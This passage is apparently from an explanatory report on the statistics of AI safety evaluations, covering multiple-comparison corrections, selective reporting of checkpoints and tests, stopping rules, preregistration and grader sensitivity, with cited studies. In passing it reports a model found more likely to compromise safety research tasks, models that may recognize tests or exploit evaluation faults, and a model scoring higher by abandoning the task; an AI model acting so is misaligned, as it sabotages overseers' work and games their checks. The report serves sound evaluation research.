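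Example A is not significant after any of the three corrections. Software usually reports a corrected result as an adjusted p-value, which the analyst compares with the ordinary 0.05 threshold. Example A's adjusted p-value is 0.36 with Bonferroni, 0.22 with Holm and 0.072 with Benjamini-Hochberg.

### Corrections in three studies from 2026

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library for comparing models and applies it to a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o at the top.

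Each of these three gaps would have been significant if tested alone, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Because the other 33 pairs had already passed, Holm's cut-offs for the last three were 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. These cut-offs would have been the same in a family of just the eight neighboring pairs. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, all 36 results would have been significant, as is always the case when every p-value in the family is below 0.05.

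Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so had to use an unpaired test. The adjusted p-value for all three gaps was 0.065, so a paired test might well have found them significant.

*Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared ways of prompting a model rather than different models. Each request asked for a short program and told the model to give one of the program's variables an offensive name. One method, Dual Reasoning, made the model check the request for harmful content first. The paper compared this method with four other prompts on six models, two benchmarks and six measures, for a total of 288 comparisons. After Holm's correction, 258 of them were significant.

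Even without correction, only about 14 of the 288 comparisons would be significant if there were no true differences, so chance can't explain 258. But some of the 258 count the same finding twice. Two of the six measures are the same score on different scales, so 48 of the 288 comparisons are duplicates. The 258 also include changes for the worse. On one benchmark, the share of correct programs from the model CodeGemma fell from 28.05% to 4.27% with Dual Reasoning.

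Holm's method also uses each p-value as given, so it can't correct for clustering that the original test ignored. The smaller benchmark's 820 prompts are 164 programming tasks, each repeated with five different offensive words. The main effects are probably large enough to remain significant after a correction for this clustering. For GPT-5.4-mini on this benchmark, the share of responses with a correct program that avoided the word and came with a warning rose from 17.56% to 88.66%.

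*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, is a much weaker case. It tested five models on five items per task (five per language in a multilingual knowledge test), then compared the best and worst model on each of five tasks. One of the five differences was significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.048). That task asked about India's digital identity and payment systems, and a model should refuse to help with fraud but answer ordinary queries. Two models got 5 out of 5, and DeepSeek-R1 14B got 1 out of 5.

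With five tasks, the adjusted p-value is 0.24 under all three corrections. Even this is too low, because the best and worst models were chosen after scoring, which selected the most extreme of the ten possible pairs among five models. If all five had the same true success rate of 64%, the average on this task, the best and worst would still differ by at least four items in about 11% of repeats. Two other tasks had average rates of 60% and 64%, so under the same assumption of equal models, the chance of such a gap on at least one of these three tasks would be nearly a third.

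No result from this design could have passed a full Bonferroni correction. Ten pairs of models on five tasks make 50 possible comparisons, which lowers the cut-off to 0.001, but the lowest p-value Fisher's test can give with five items per model is 0.008. The ministry's paper says it made no correction because the tests were descriptive, and it recommends at least 50 items per task. Calling the tests descriptive is fair for a pilot, but the paper goes beyond description when it concludes from DeepSeek's four failures that such questions are harder for reasoning models.

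### What counts as the family

The number of tests to correct for is often a matter of choice. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of training models to be warm toward users. They tested four models on two safety measures in two experiments, 16 tests in all, and treated the four tests for each combination of experiment and measure as a family. Grouping the same p-values in other ways gives quite different numbers of significant results.

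| Correction | Family | Significant results out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each test alone | 13 |
| Bonferroni, as in the paper | Four models at a time | 8 |
| Bonferroni | All 16 tests | 6 |
| Holm | All 16 tests | 8 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | All 16 tests | 13 |

Critics of correction often argue that a family of tests has no natural limit. By their reasoning, an analyst who must correct for every test in a paper should also correct for every test in a career. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replies that treating each test in isolation is also extreme, and that grouping tests into families is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", much like choosing a sample size or the smallest effect that matters.

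Greenland and Hofman (2019) argue in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism* that the purpose of the analysis should determine the family of comparisons. They distinguish searching for leads worth following up from accurately summarizing many related effects, and favor hierarchical models for the second task.

For a system card, a workable rule is to group all the results that could have supported the same claim into one family of tests. If the developer would have written "the new model is safer" after an improvement on any of 40 measures, the family has at least 40 tests. If the claim is that the model gives fewer unsafe answers to self-harm requests, and the developer planned to report that measure whatever the result, the family may have only one. The developer should define the family before testing, because it could otherwise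 avoid correcting for 40 tests by presenting each measure as a separate study. The correction also has to cover tests the developer ran but didn't publish.

### The case against routine correction

The psychologist Mark Rubin argues that many corrections answer the wrong question. Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, distinguishes three kinds of claim. In terms of a system card, they are:

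- **The new model is safer on at least one measure.** A single false positive is enough to make this claim wrongly, so the analyst should correct for the number of tests.
- **The new model is safer on every measure.** All the tests have to be significant, so extra tests give no extra chance of error, and the claim needs no correction.
- **The new model is safer on this particular measure.** Only one test bears on the claim, and its error rate is 5% however many other tests the developer runs.

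Most researchers make claims of the last kind. In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) accepts that 20 tests have a 64% chance of at least one false positive but considers that figure irrelevant to any single test. A researcher who applies a Bonferroni correction and then discusses each result separately loses statistical power without gaining anything. Rubin (2021) says researchers needn't worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking".

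Some medical statisticians take a similar view of trials that test several treatments at once. Parker and Weir (2020), in *Non-adjustment for multiple testing in multi-arm trials of distinct treatments*, argue that the default should be not to correct for multiple tests if the treatments are distinct. By analogy, tests of cyberattacks and of eating disorder advice measure different things, so it seems odd that running one should raise the standard of evidence for the other.

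In a 2022 review of Rubin's shorter article, the statistician Jelle Goeman answers with a cartoon in which scientists test whether any of 20 colors of jelly bean causes acne. One color gives a significant result, and a newspaper puts it on the front page. Rubin treats the family-wise error rate as relevant only to the claim that at least one color causes acne. Goeman points out that the rate is the probability of making any false claim in the study, whichever colors really cause acne. If two of the 20 colors did, uncorrected testing would still produce at least one false claim about the others 60% of the time, compared with 64% if no color did.

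Goeman also finds a contradiction in Rubin's position. Under that position, a researcher could claim without correction that teal jelly beans cause acne, but would need a correction to claim that at least one color does, even though the second claim follows from the first.

For safety claims, the most important issue is which results a study emphasizes. Goeman would consider uncorrected tests defensible only if the study presented all the results side by side with equal weight. When someone picks out the significant result, readers see only the tests where chance helped produce significance. If the developer in Example A tested 20 areas, none of which had changed, and announced the best result, that result would be a fall with a p-value of 0.036 or lower about 30% of the time.

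Rubin's argument works for a reader who chose one measure before opening the card. A child safety organization that always looks up the child safety score will see a false change in that score in no more than 5% of cards, whatever else the cards contain. It doesn't work for a developer's summary, which highlights results because of how they turned out.

### Claimed improvements and feared regressions

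Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces the risk of reporting a false improvement, but it also makes a real regression harder to detect. Suppose the new model's unsafe rate in one area has truly risen by 3 points, and the developer tests that area with 500 prompts that vary as in Example B.

| Tests in the family | Chance that the rise is significant after Bonferroni |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 20 | 42% |
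| 120 | 24% |

The regression and the data on it are the same in every row, so a developer could make a regression non-significant just by adding more measures to the card. Suppose the 0.012 in the list of ten p-values belongs to a rise in help with surveillance. The rise would not be significant under either Bonferroni or Holm. If the developer had tested only that measure and two others, it would have been significant under Bonferroni, because the cut-off would have been 0.017.

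Every correction for multiple comparisons depends on an assumption about how harmful mistakes are. Rice and Krakauer (2022) work out these assumptions in *Three-Decision Methods* for tests that either state the direction of a difference or leave it undecided. If each wrong statement adds the same amount of harm, the best policy is to test each measure at its usual significance level, with no correction. If one wrong statement is as bad as any number of them, the best policy is a version of Bonferroni. If the harm depends on the share of statements that are wrong, it is a version of Benjamini-Hochberg.

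The argument for a Bonferroni correction fits an announcement that a model is safer, since one false finding of improvement may be enough to mislead the public. Regressions are closer to the situation where no correction is needed, because a model that gives more help with surveillance does the same harm whether the developer tested one other area or 100. Greenland and Hofman consider Bonferroni justified only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives do far more harm than misses to everyone concerned. Neither condition is likely to hold for a user exposed to a less safe model.

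A safety reviewer could therefore reasonably apply Holm's correction by default to the improvements a developer wants to announce, but not to regressions. Uncorrected tests will raise many false alarms, however. With 120 comparisons between equally safe models, about three would show a significant regression by chance.

The developer can filter out false alarms by retesting each flagged area on new prompts. On average, fewer than 0.1 of the three false alarms would be significant again. A second test with 2,000 prompts would almost certainly confirm a true 3-point rise. Retesting only the flagged areas takes far fewer prompts than testing every area with 2,000 from the start, but the first test would still miss such a rise 19% of the time.

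Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the developer claims that the model is no worse in any of 20 areas. The model has to pass all 20 tests to support that claim, so the error rate is not inflated. Frane makes the same point about drugs that must succeed on every outcome.

Passing every test is difficult, even for a model that is exactly as safe as the old one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 tests, and the tests are independent, it will pass all 20 only about 1% of the time. To have an 80% chance overall, it needs a 98.9% chance on each. With a 1-point margin and the variation in Example B, that takes about 8,700 prompts per area instead of 3,460. Correction can't replace this extra data. Frane similarly argues that the proper remedy for low power in superiority tests is a larger sample rather than a higher rate of false positives.

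### Naming one measure in advance

A developer can avoid most of the problem by choosing a single primary measure before testing. *Multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2024), a guideline from Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, requires no correction for a two-group trial that tests one hypothesis, fixed in advance, about one primary variable and has no interim analysis. *Statistical Gems and Cautions*, recommendations from a dental journal's statistical advisers, allows only one primary outcome per trial.

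If the developer had named Example A's measure as primary, its p-value of 0.036 would count as significant without correction, regardless of the results on the other nine measures. The developer could still report those nine, but only to describe the results or suggest further tests.

A developer with several important measures can put them in order instead. It tests each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first result that isn't significant. It can make a false claim only if it gets a false positive on the first measure that has no true difference, which happens at most 5% of the time. If Example A came first, the measure with a p-value of 0.012 second and Example B third, the developer could claim the first two improvements, but it could claim none if Example B came first.

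A primary measure is much better for supporting a claim of improvement than for finding regressions. The developer has to choose it in advance, and a new model may become less safe in an area that nobody thought important. The primary measure should therefore limit which results the developer may announce, but reviewers should remain free to investigate any others.

### What a composite score can hide

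Combining the measures into a composite score also reduces many tests to one. It can reduce noise too, but it has the same weakness as a single margin for an overall score.

The India Fairness Index in *Inspect India Evals* is the average of four scores: factual knowledge, lack of bias, refusal of harmful requests, and safe handling of identity and payment questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored only 20% on the identity and payment questions, but it came third of five models with an index of 65.2%, largely because it scored 80.6% on factual knowledge. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 60% on the identity and payment questions but had a lower index, 57.5%. Someone using the index to choose between these two models for a government payment service could easily pick the wrong one, although five identity and payment questions are too few to be sure of either model's score on them.

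The composite score in Tan and colleagues' study runs from 0 to 4 and combines whether the code works, whether the model avoids the offensive word and whether it warns the user. CodeGemma's average rose from 0.85 to 1.12 even though its share of correct programs on the same benchmark fell to 4.27%. Tan and colleagues inspected the responses and found that most contained no code. The score rose because the model avoided the offensive word more often, mainly by no longer doing the task.

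The weights in a composite score are also value judgments. Tan and colleagues deliberately give 1 point both to a working program that contains the offensive word without a warning and to a response that warns the user but contains no usable code. A safety reviewer might well rank the second response higher, and different weights could change which of two models gets the better score.

A developer who uses a composite score should therefore fix its weights before testing and publish the score for each component. Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, has separate sections on evaluating the components of a composite and on reporting their individual results.

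## Selective reporting

Selective reporting means choosing what to run, analyze or publish based on the results. For example, a developer may test ten versions of a model and publish the score of one, or run five tests and publish three. The p-values can then be misleading even if every published number is true, because a p-value is valid only if the developer would have reported the same comparison whatever the result. Outsiders often can't correct for multiple comparisons because they don't know how many the developer made. Selective reporting needn't be dishonest, since developers have to decide which version to release and when to stop testing, and it is natural to look at the scores first.

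### Choosing the best checkpoint

Training produces several saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer picks one to release. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true unsafe rate of 4%, and the developer tests each on its own 500 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 0.88 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the checkpoint with the lowest measured unsafe rate will typically score about 1.35 points below its true rate.

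The last column below gives the chance that the best checkpoint looks significantly safer than an old model with the same true rate, also tested on 500 separate prompts. The figures use the normal approximation.

| Checkpoints tested | Average score of the best one | Chance of a significant "improvement" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.65% | 14% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 32% |

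If all ten checkpoints answered the same 500 prompts, their scores would share some of the noise. With a correlation of 0.40, as in Example A, the best score would still be about 1 point too low.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score is sensible, because if the checkpoints really differ, the best-scoring one is probably safer than average. But publishing the score that led to the choice is an error, because the selection inflates it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures this inflation by scoring the chosen checkpoint both on the items used to choose it and on unseen items. Any extra gain on the items used to choose it comes from the selection.

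The same bias affects public rankings even when nobody hides anything. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. To estimate how much luck had helped them, the researchers repeatedly drew about 270 of the tasks at random, ranked the entries on those tasks, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that luck had inflated the top score by 0.9 points. Of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025, 7 were smaller than that.

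Xu and colleagues checked the method on 14 benchmarks by ranking the entries on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A safety team could apply the correction to its checkpoints only if it had kept the results for all of them.

### Choosing the baseline, the tests and the grader

A developer can also choose which older model to compare against. If three earlier models each have a true rate of 4%, the worst of their scores on 500 prompts will average about 4.7%. A developer who compares the best of ten new checkpoints with the worst of three old models should expect a fall of about 2.1 points even if all of them are equally safe, compared with the fall of 2.4 points in Example A.

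Some choices of baseline are harder to judge because there are good reasons for using each baseline. Readers then need to see the comparison with each one, as in Anthropic's September card, which compared the model's audit score with those of both Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

Leaving out tests has a similar effect. If a developer runs five independent tests on two equally safe models, the chance of at least one significant improvement is 12%. Readers who see only the significant result have no reason to correct for the other four tests. Leaving out the worst results biases the average even if the developer publishes most of its tests. If it drops the 5 worst of 20 comparisons between equally safe models, the other 15 will show an average improvement of about 0.4 standard errors.

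The developer can also choose how the grader is set up. In Example B, suppose that an AI judge rates harm from 0 to 10, and that 9 of the answers it marked unsafe were only just over the threshold, 7 from the new model and 2 from the old one. If the developer raises the threshold so that these 9 count as safe, the new model has 17 unsafe answers and the old one 18, so a rise of 0.8 points becomes a fall of 0.2. The comparison is biased if the developer chose the threshold after seeing which model it favored, even if the threshold is reasonable and applied equally to both models.

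The choice of scoring rule can change a score by more than the difference between two models. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research ability. The company first reported a score of about 0.15, allowing one attempt per task, and later recalculated it as about 0.72, allowing several. Allowing one attempt may be right for some purposes, but a developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability has a reason to prefer it.

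### Choosing when to stop

Suppose that two models are equally safe, and a developer tests them in batches of 100 prompts, calculates a p-value after each batch, and stops as soon as it is below 0.05. Each additional look at the data raises the probability of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the overall false-positive rate for different numbers of equally spaced looks.

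| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five independent tests would give a false positive rate of 23%. The rate for five looks is lower because each look includes the data from the earlier ones, as the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* explains.

A developer who wants to report "no significant regression" has the opposite incentive, which is to stop early. A test on all 500 prompts in Example B would detect a true rise of 3 points about 81% of the time, but a test on the first 100 would detect it only about 25% of the time.

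Medical researchers dealt with repeated looks by setting stricter cut-offs in advance. In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed using the same cut-off at every look. For five looks, a p-value cut-off of about 0.016 keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published an alternative with very strict early cut-offs and a last cut-off of about 0.041 for five looks. If Example A's p-value of 0.036 came from the last of five looks, it would be significant under the second plan but not under the first, so the developer has to choose the plan before testing too.

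Newer methods allow any number of looks at the data, at any time. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for cheaper model evaluation, is designed to give intervals that remain valid whenever the analyst stops. A simple test of this kind calculates a Bayes factor for the split of disagreements between two models and rejects equality only if the factor reaches 20. With a uniform prior, 28 disagreements would have to split at least 22 to 6, whereas an ordinary test needs only the 20 to 8 of Example A. This stricter requirement lets the analyst stop at any time, but a developer who can plan the looks in advance will usually get more power from a fixed plan.

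*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when the Bayesian interval for a score is narrower than a width the user chooses. Using precision as the criterion avoids the incentive to stop on a good result. In nine trial settings, each with about 200 items and 10 answers per item, a width of 5 points would have made 57% to 97% of the answers unnecessary. Stopping early would have changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

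Precision still depends partly on the result. An interval for a rare failure is narrowest when the test has found no failures, so the rule could stop the test after a lucky run. Pilditch guards against this by treating the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. A width of 5 points is still too coarse for Example B, where the old model's unsafe rate was 4%. A safety comparison would need a much narrower interval, so stopping early would save less.

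### Tuning against the same test

Developers often use a safety test during development as well as for the final report. They adjust the training data or the system prompt, run the test, and keep the change if the score improves. If a developer tries 50 system prompts that all have a true unsafe rate of 4%, the best one will score about 2%, as in the last row of the checkpoint table.

Repeated tuning can also change the model in ways that help only on the test. A developer could train a model to refuse the 20 prompts it failed and bring its score close to zero, while the model still answered other dangerous requests as before. No statistical correction to the old scores can fix this. The developer has to test the model on new prompts, and the gap between the two scores shows how much of the improvement was specific to the original prompts.

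In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between which version scored best on the prompts used for tuning and how well the whole procedure, including the tuning, performs on new data. A reported score might answer either question, but users experience the performance on new data. In experiments with 11 open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test, the reporting method could change the conclusion about whether a tuned version was better than the default.

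Their remedy, SIREN (unrelated to Anthropic's sandbox test), starts with a fixed shortlist of candidates and a set of prompts not used in tuning. It splits the prompts in two, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and repeats this with many different splits. Repetition makes better use of the data than a single split. In the earlier example with 500 prompts, a single split that used half to choose a checkpoint and half to report its score would raise the standard error from 0.88 to 1.24 points.

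In SIREN's main experiments, a candidate that scores 90% gets only about 11% more weight than one that scores 80%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. That may be well below the performance of the version a developer would release. For a safety report, it is simpler to choose a checkpoint and then test it once on held-out prompts, which nobody has used during development. The developer can't keep reusing these prompts, because after a few rounds of "final" tests they become another tuning set.

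### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over selective submission concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by general quality. Users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score for each AI model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the site using records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some providers could test several private variants at once and publish only the one they preferred. In a random sample of matches collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 from Meta were on the site's separate ranking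 for image tasks. They found none from academic laboratories.

The researchers submitted the same model twice under different names to show that noise alone can produce a better score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

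The paper's simulations of the gain are less reliable. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. It puts the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for.

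LMArena also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so chance could explain the difference between their scores. This is correct, but it supports the criticism. With margins of about 21 points, each score had a standard error of about 11. Choosing the better of two identical copies would then overstate the score by about 6 points on average, and choosing the best of 27 would overstate it by about 22. LMArena's own estimate of 11 points for 50 tests fits a standard error of about 5. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes a variant had when the provider chose it.

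New votes reduce the bias, as LMArena argues. If a provider chose a variant after 2,000 votes, another 2,000 would halve the bias, and counting only the new votes would remove it. LMArena planned to label a released model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the provider had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each provider to perhaps three private variants at a time.

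Private testing also gives providers more of the site's prompts to train on. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the Arena itself. The experiment still shows that training on similar prompts can raise a score, and safety tests are usually more like ArenaHard than live voting.

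### How selection lowers severity

According to error statistics, all these practices weaken the evidence for a claim in the same way. A claim passes a severe test only if a favorable result would be unlikely if the claim were false, and selective reporting makes a favorable result likely whether or not the claim is true.

Suppose a checkpoint gives 12 unsafe answers in 500, or 2.4%. If the developer tested only this checkpoint, the claim that its true rate is below 4% has a severity of about 0.97, because a checkpoint with a true rate of 4% would score worse than 2.4% about 97% of the time. If the developer tested ten checkpoints and published the best score, that score would be worse than 2.4% only if all ten scored worse. With true rates of 4%, the probability of that is about 0.71 (the unrounded 0.97 to the tenth power), so the severity is lower even though the published checkpoint, its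 answers and its score are the same.

In *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity*, Rubin (2025) gives a similar calculation for unpublished tests. A researcher plans three tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that was significant. The chance of a false positive across the three tests is 14%, so the minimum severity is 0.86 instead of 0.95. Rubin accepts that this follows from Mayo's theory, but doesn't think the other two tests matter to a claim that concerns only the reported one.

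Readers can make these adjustments only if they know how many checkpoints, tests or looks at the data there were. If the developer doesn't disclose the number, the severity is unknown, and a cautious reader should treat it as low.

### What developers publish

Several reviews examine whether a reader could tell from the published material that a developer had left checkpoints or tests out of its report. No published review has counted these omissions, which would be hard for outsiders to do.

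Stein-Perlman looked at how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their 2025 claims that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that the companies rarely said which results would have changed their conclusions. A developer that hasn't committed to a threshold can interpret almost any score as reassuring. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three, yet OpenAI didn't explain why these results were compatible with its conclusion. Anthropic gave thresholds for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant. When it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic also said that one biology test was no longer valid for ruling out danger, but it didn't repeat this for Claude 4.

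In the review, Stein-Perlman also argues that companies underestimate their models by testing them badly. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 in tests by the evaluator METR. Anthropic said the two scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman calls the examples of poor testing cherry-picked, since public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. They show that the problem occurs, but not how often. In the comments, one reader defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds, arguing that current tests are weak evidence of usefulness in real life.

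Developers can also choose whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), a study from the research organization FAR.AI, found that most companies reported results for only one of the two. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported tests of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and Google reported only tests of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on.

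FAR.AI researchers showed why both knowledge and compliance matter by testing four models on chemistry questions and then on dangerous requests based on them. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky if only knowledge had been reported. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but answered only 45% of the questions correctly, a difference from o1 that compliance scores alone would have hidden. These models are now old, but evaluators of new models face the same choice of what to report.

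Readers can miss a regression even when a report includes it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in 2026 by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the card, tests by the UK AI Security Institute found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Resistance to hidden instructions and the handling of self-harm had also worsened. The analysis says the card reports these regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and finds comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

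This is a milder fault than leaving the results out, because a careful reader can find them. Simula also credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about test material that leaked into training. But several of Anthropic's best results depend on internal software, private methods or very large computing budgets, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

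The most detailed proposal for better reports is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts. Under this standard, developers should state the number of test items and runs, the exact model version, the safeguards in force and the uncertainty in each score. They should also state what results would count against their conclusion and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

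These requirements would address most of Stein-Perlman's complaints. They would do less about selective reporting, because the summary checklist has no item for how many other checkpoints or unpublished tests the developer tried. McCaslin and colleagues do, however, warn that the practices found on Chatbot Arena could spread to safety testing. It would help to add a list of every version the developer tested and every safety test it ran on the released version.

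### Does preregistration help?

Preregistration means publishing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. For a safety comparison, the plan would name the baseline, the prompts, the grader and its threshold, the margin, the number of times the results will be analyzed, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Much of this already exists as code, so a developer could commit to the plan by publishing the code, or a cryptographic hash of it if the prompts are secret.

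Rubin argues that preregistration does less for severity than its supporters believe. Part of the argument is that Popper measured severity by how much more probable a hypothesis makes the result than background knowledge alone does. That ratio stays the same however many other tests the researcher ran. Popper relied on criticism from other scientists to expose weak tests, so he didn't need a record of the researcher's plans. This argument is weak for safety scores, because outside critics often can't rerun the test or see what the developer left out.

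The other part of the argument starts from Mayo's definition of severity. Supporters of preregistration describe it as "a plan, not a prison", which researchers may change if something unexpected happens. Rubin points out that an error rate describes what would happen over many repetitions of the procedure. If researchers may change the analysis whenever the data seem to require it, different samples will lead to different analyses. Nobody can say how many different analyses there would be, so nobody can calculate the error rate, even for a study that followed its plan exactly.

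Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans. In the research Rubin cites, between 59% and 93% of preregistered psychology studies did so in at least one respect, as did 84% of a sample from neuroscience. The average across five fields was about three-quarters.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens, whose defense of preregistration Rubin was answering, holds that other researchers can judge each change by asking which other analyses would have been defensible and whether those give the same result. Mayo and the statistician David Cox had earlier argued that switching to a different analysis needs a correction if the reason was its smaller p-value, but not if the data violated the first analysis's assumptions. Rubin answers that even well-motivated switches add to the number of possible tests. Mayo commented on a draft of Rubin's paper and doesn't agree with all of it.

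A flexible plan has no exact error rate, as Rubin says, but it can still be better than no plan. The formula behind the 14% figure treats the tests as independent, whereas alternative analyses of the same data usually give similar answers. Rubin's main example is a switch between two versions of the *t*-test. When both groups are the same size, the two versions give the same test statistic, so switching would hardly affect the error rate. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints raises the error rate far more, and a published plan would let readers detect it.

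Rubin also makes an exception for quality control in factories, where the testers know their procedure well and can stick to the plan. Safety evaluation is similar, since developers run much the same test on each new model. But a new model can still make the planned analysis unsuitable, for example by recognizing the test or exploiting a fault in the software. The developer should then publish the result of the original analysis beside the revised one.

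### Opening the results to others

Publishing the graded result for every prompt would let outsiders run paired tests, correct for clustering and try other thresholds. In the altered version of Example B, they would see that the direction of the change depended on the threshold. If the developer also published the answers, outsiders could regrade them. But published prompts can end up in the training data of later models, and some answers contain dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government institute, and including the body's statement in the report. Neither approach reveals a checkpoint or a test that the developer never mentioned.

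Outside evaluators can keep the prompts secret and choose the grader themselves, which removes several ways for the developer to select favorable results. The Mythos 5 result shows that outside evaluators can find regressions that a developer then publishes. But Chatbot Arena, also an outside evaluator, let providers submit many variants and keep most of the scores private. An outside test protects against selective reporting only if the evaluator records every version it receives and can publish the results without the developer's permission.

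## Whether both models took the same test

Suppose the developer in Example A had taken the old model's 6.0% from a system card published a year before the new model's 3.6%, instead of testing both models in the same week. Between the two tests, the developer switched to another AI grader, allowed the model more reasoning and changed how the software handles errors. Any of these changes could have lowered the score even if the new model is no safer than the old one.

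A larger test doesn't correct for differences in how the two models were tested. If the new grader alone lowers the measured unsafe rate by 1 point, a test with 50,000 prompts would measure that fall with a standard error of about 0.1 points, and the p-value would be tiny. Chance could not explain the fall, but concluding that the model is safer would still be a fallacy of rejection.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write the problem as an equation. The score on item *i* is

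*φᵢ* = *θᵢ* + *s*(*xᵢ*) + *r*(*h*) + *g*(*c*) + *εᵢ*

Here *θᵢ* is the quantity of interest, *s* the effect of how the item is phrased, *r* the effect of settings such as temperature, and *g* the effect of context such as the system prompt. Only *εᵢ* is random and averages out over many prompts. In a comparison, *s*, *r* and *g* cancel if both models are tested under the same conditions and those conditions affect both in the same way.

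### A different grader

An AI grader's verdicts depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, a widely used safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the same answers under 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded unsafe ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions.

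Most of the variation came from simple rewording. Sonnet 4.6's answers had an unsafe rate of 4.8% under one version and 18.7% under another that differed only in phrasing. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and the safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks. The models in between often changed order. For example, GLM-5 looked less safe than Sonnet 4.6 under some versions and safer under others. Successive releases from one developer often score as close together as those two. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version was the most accurate.

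Changing the grading model can also change the results. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compared two common safety graders on 25 models and 10 types of attack, and found discrepancies that could change how models rank. Graders sometimes disagree about what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), Claude Haiku marked most answers in one category unsafe on the ground that an AI shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields at all, while other graders were more lenient.

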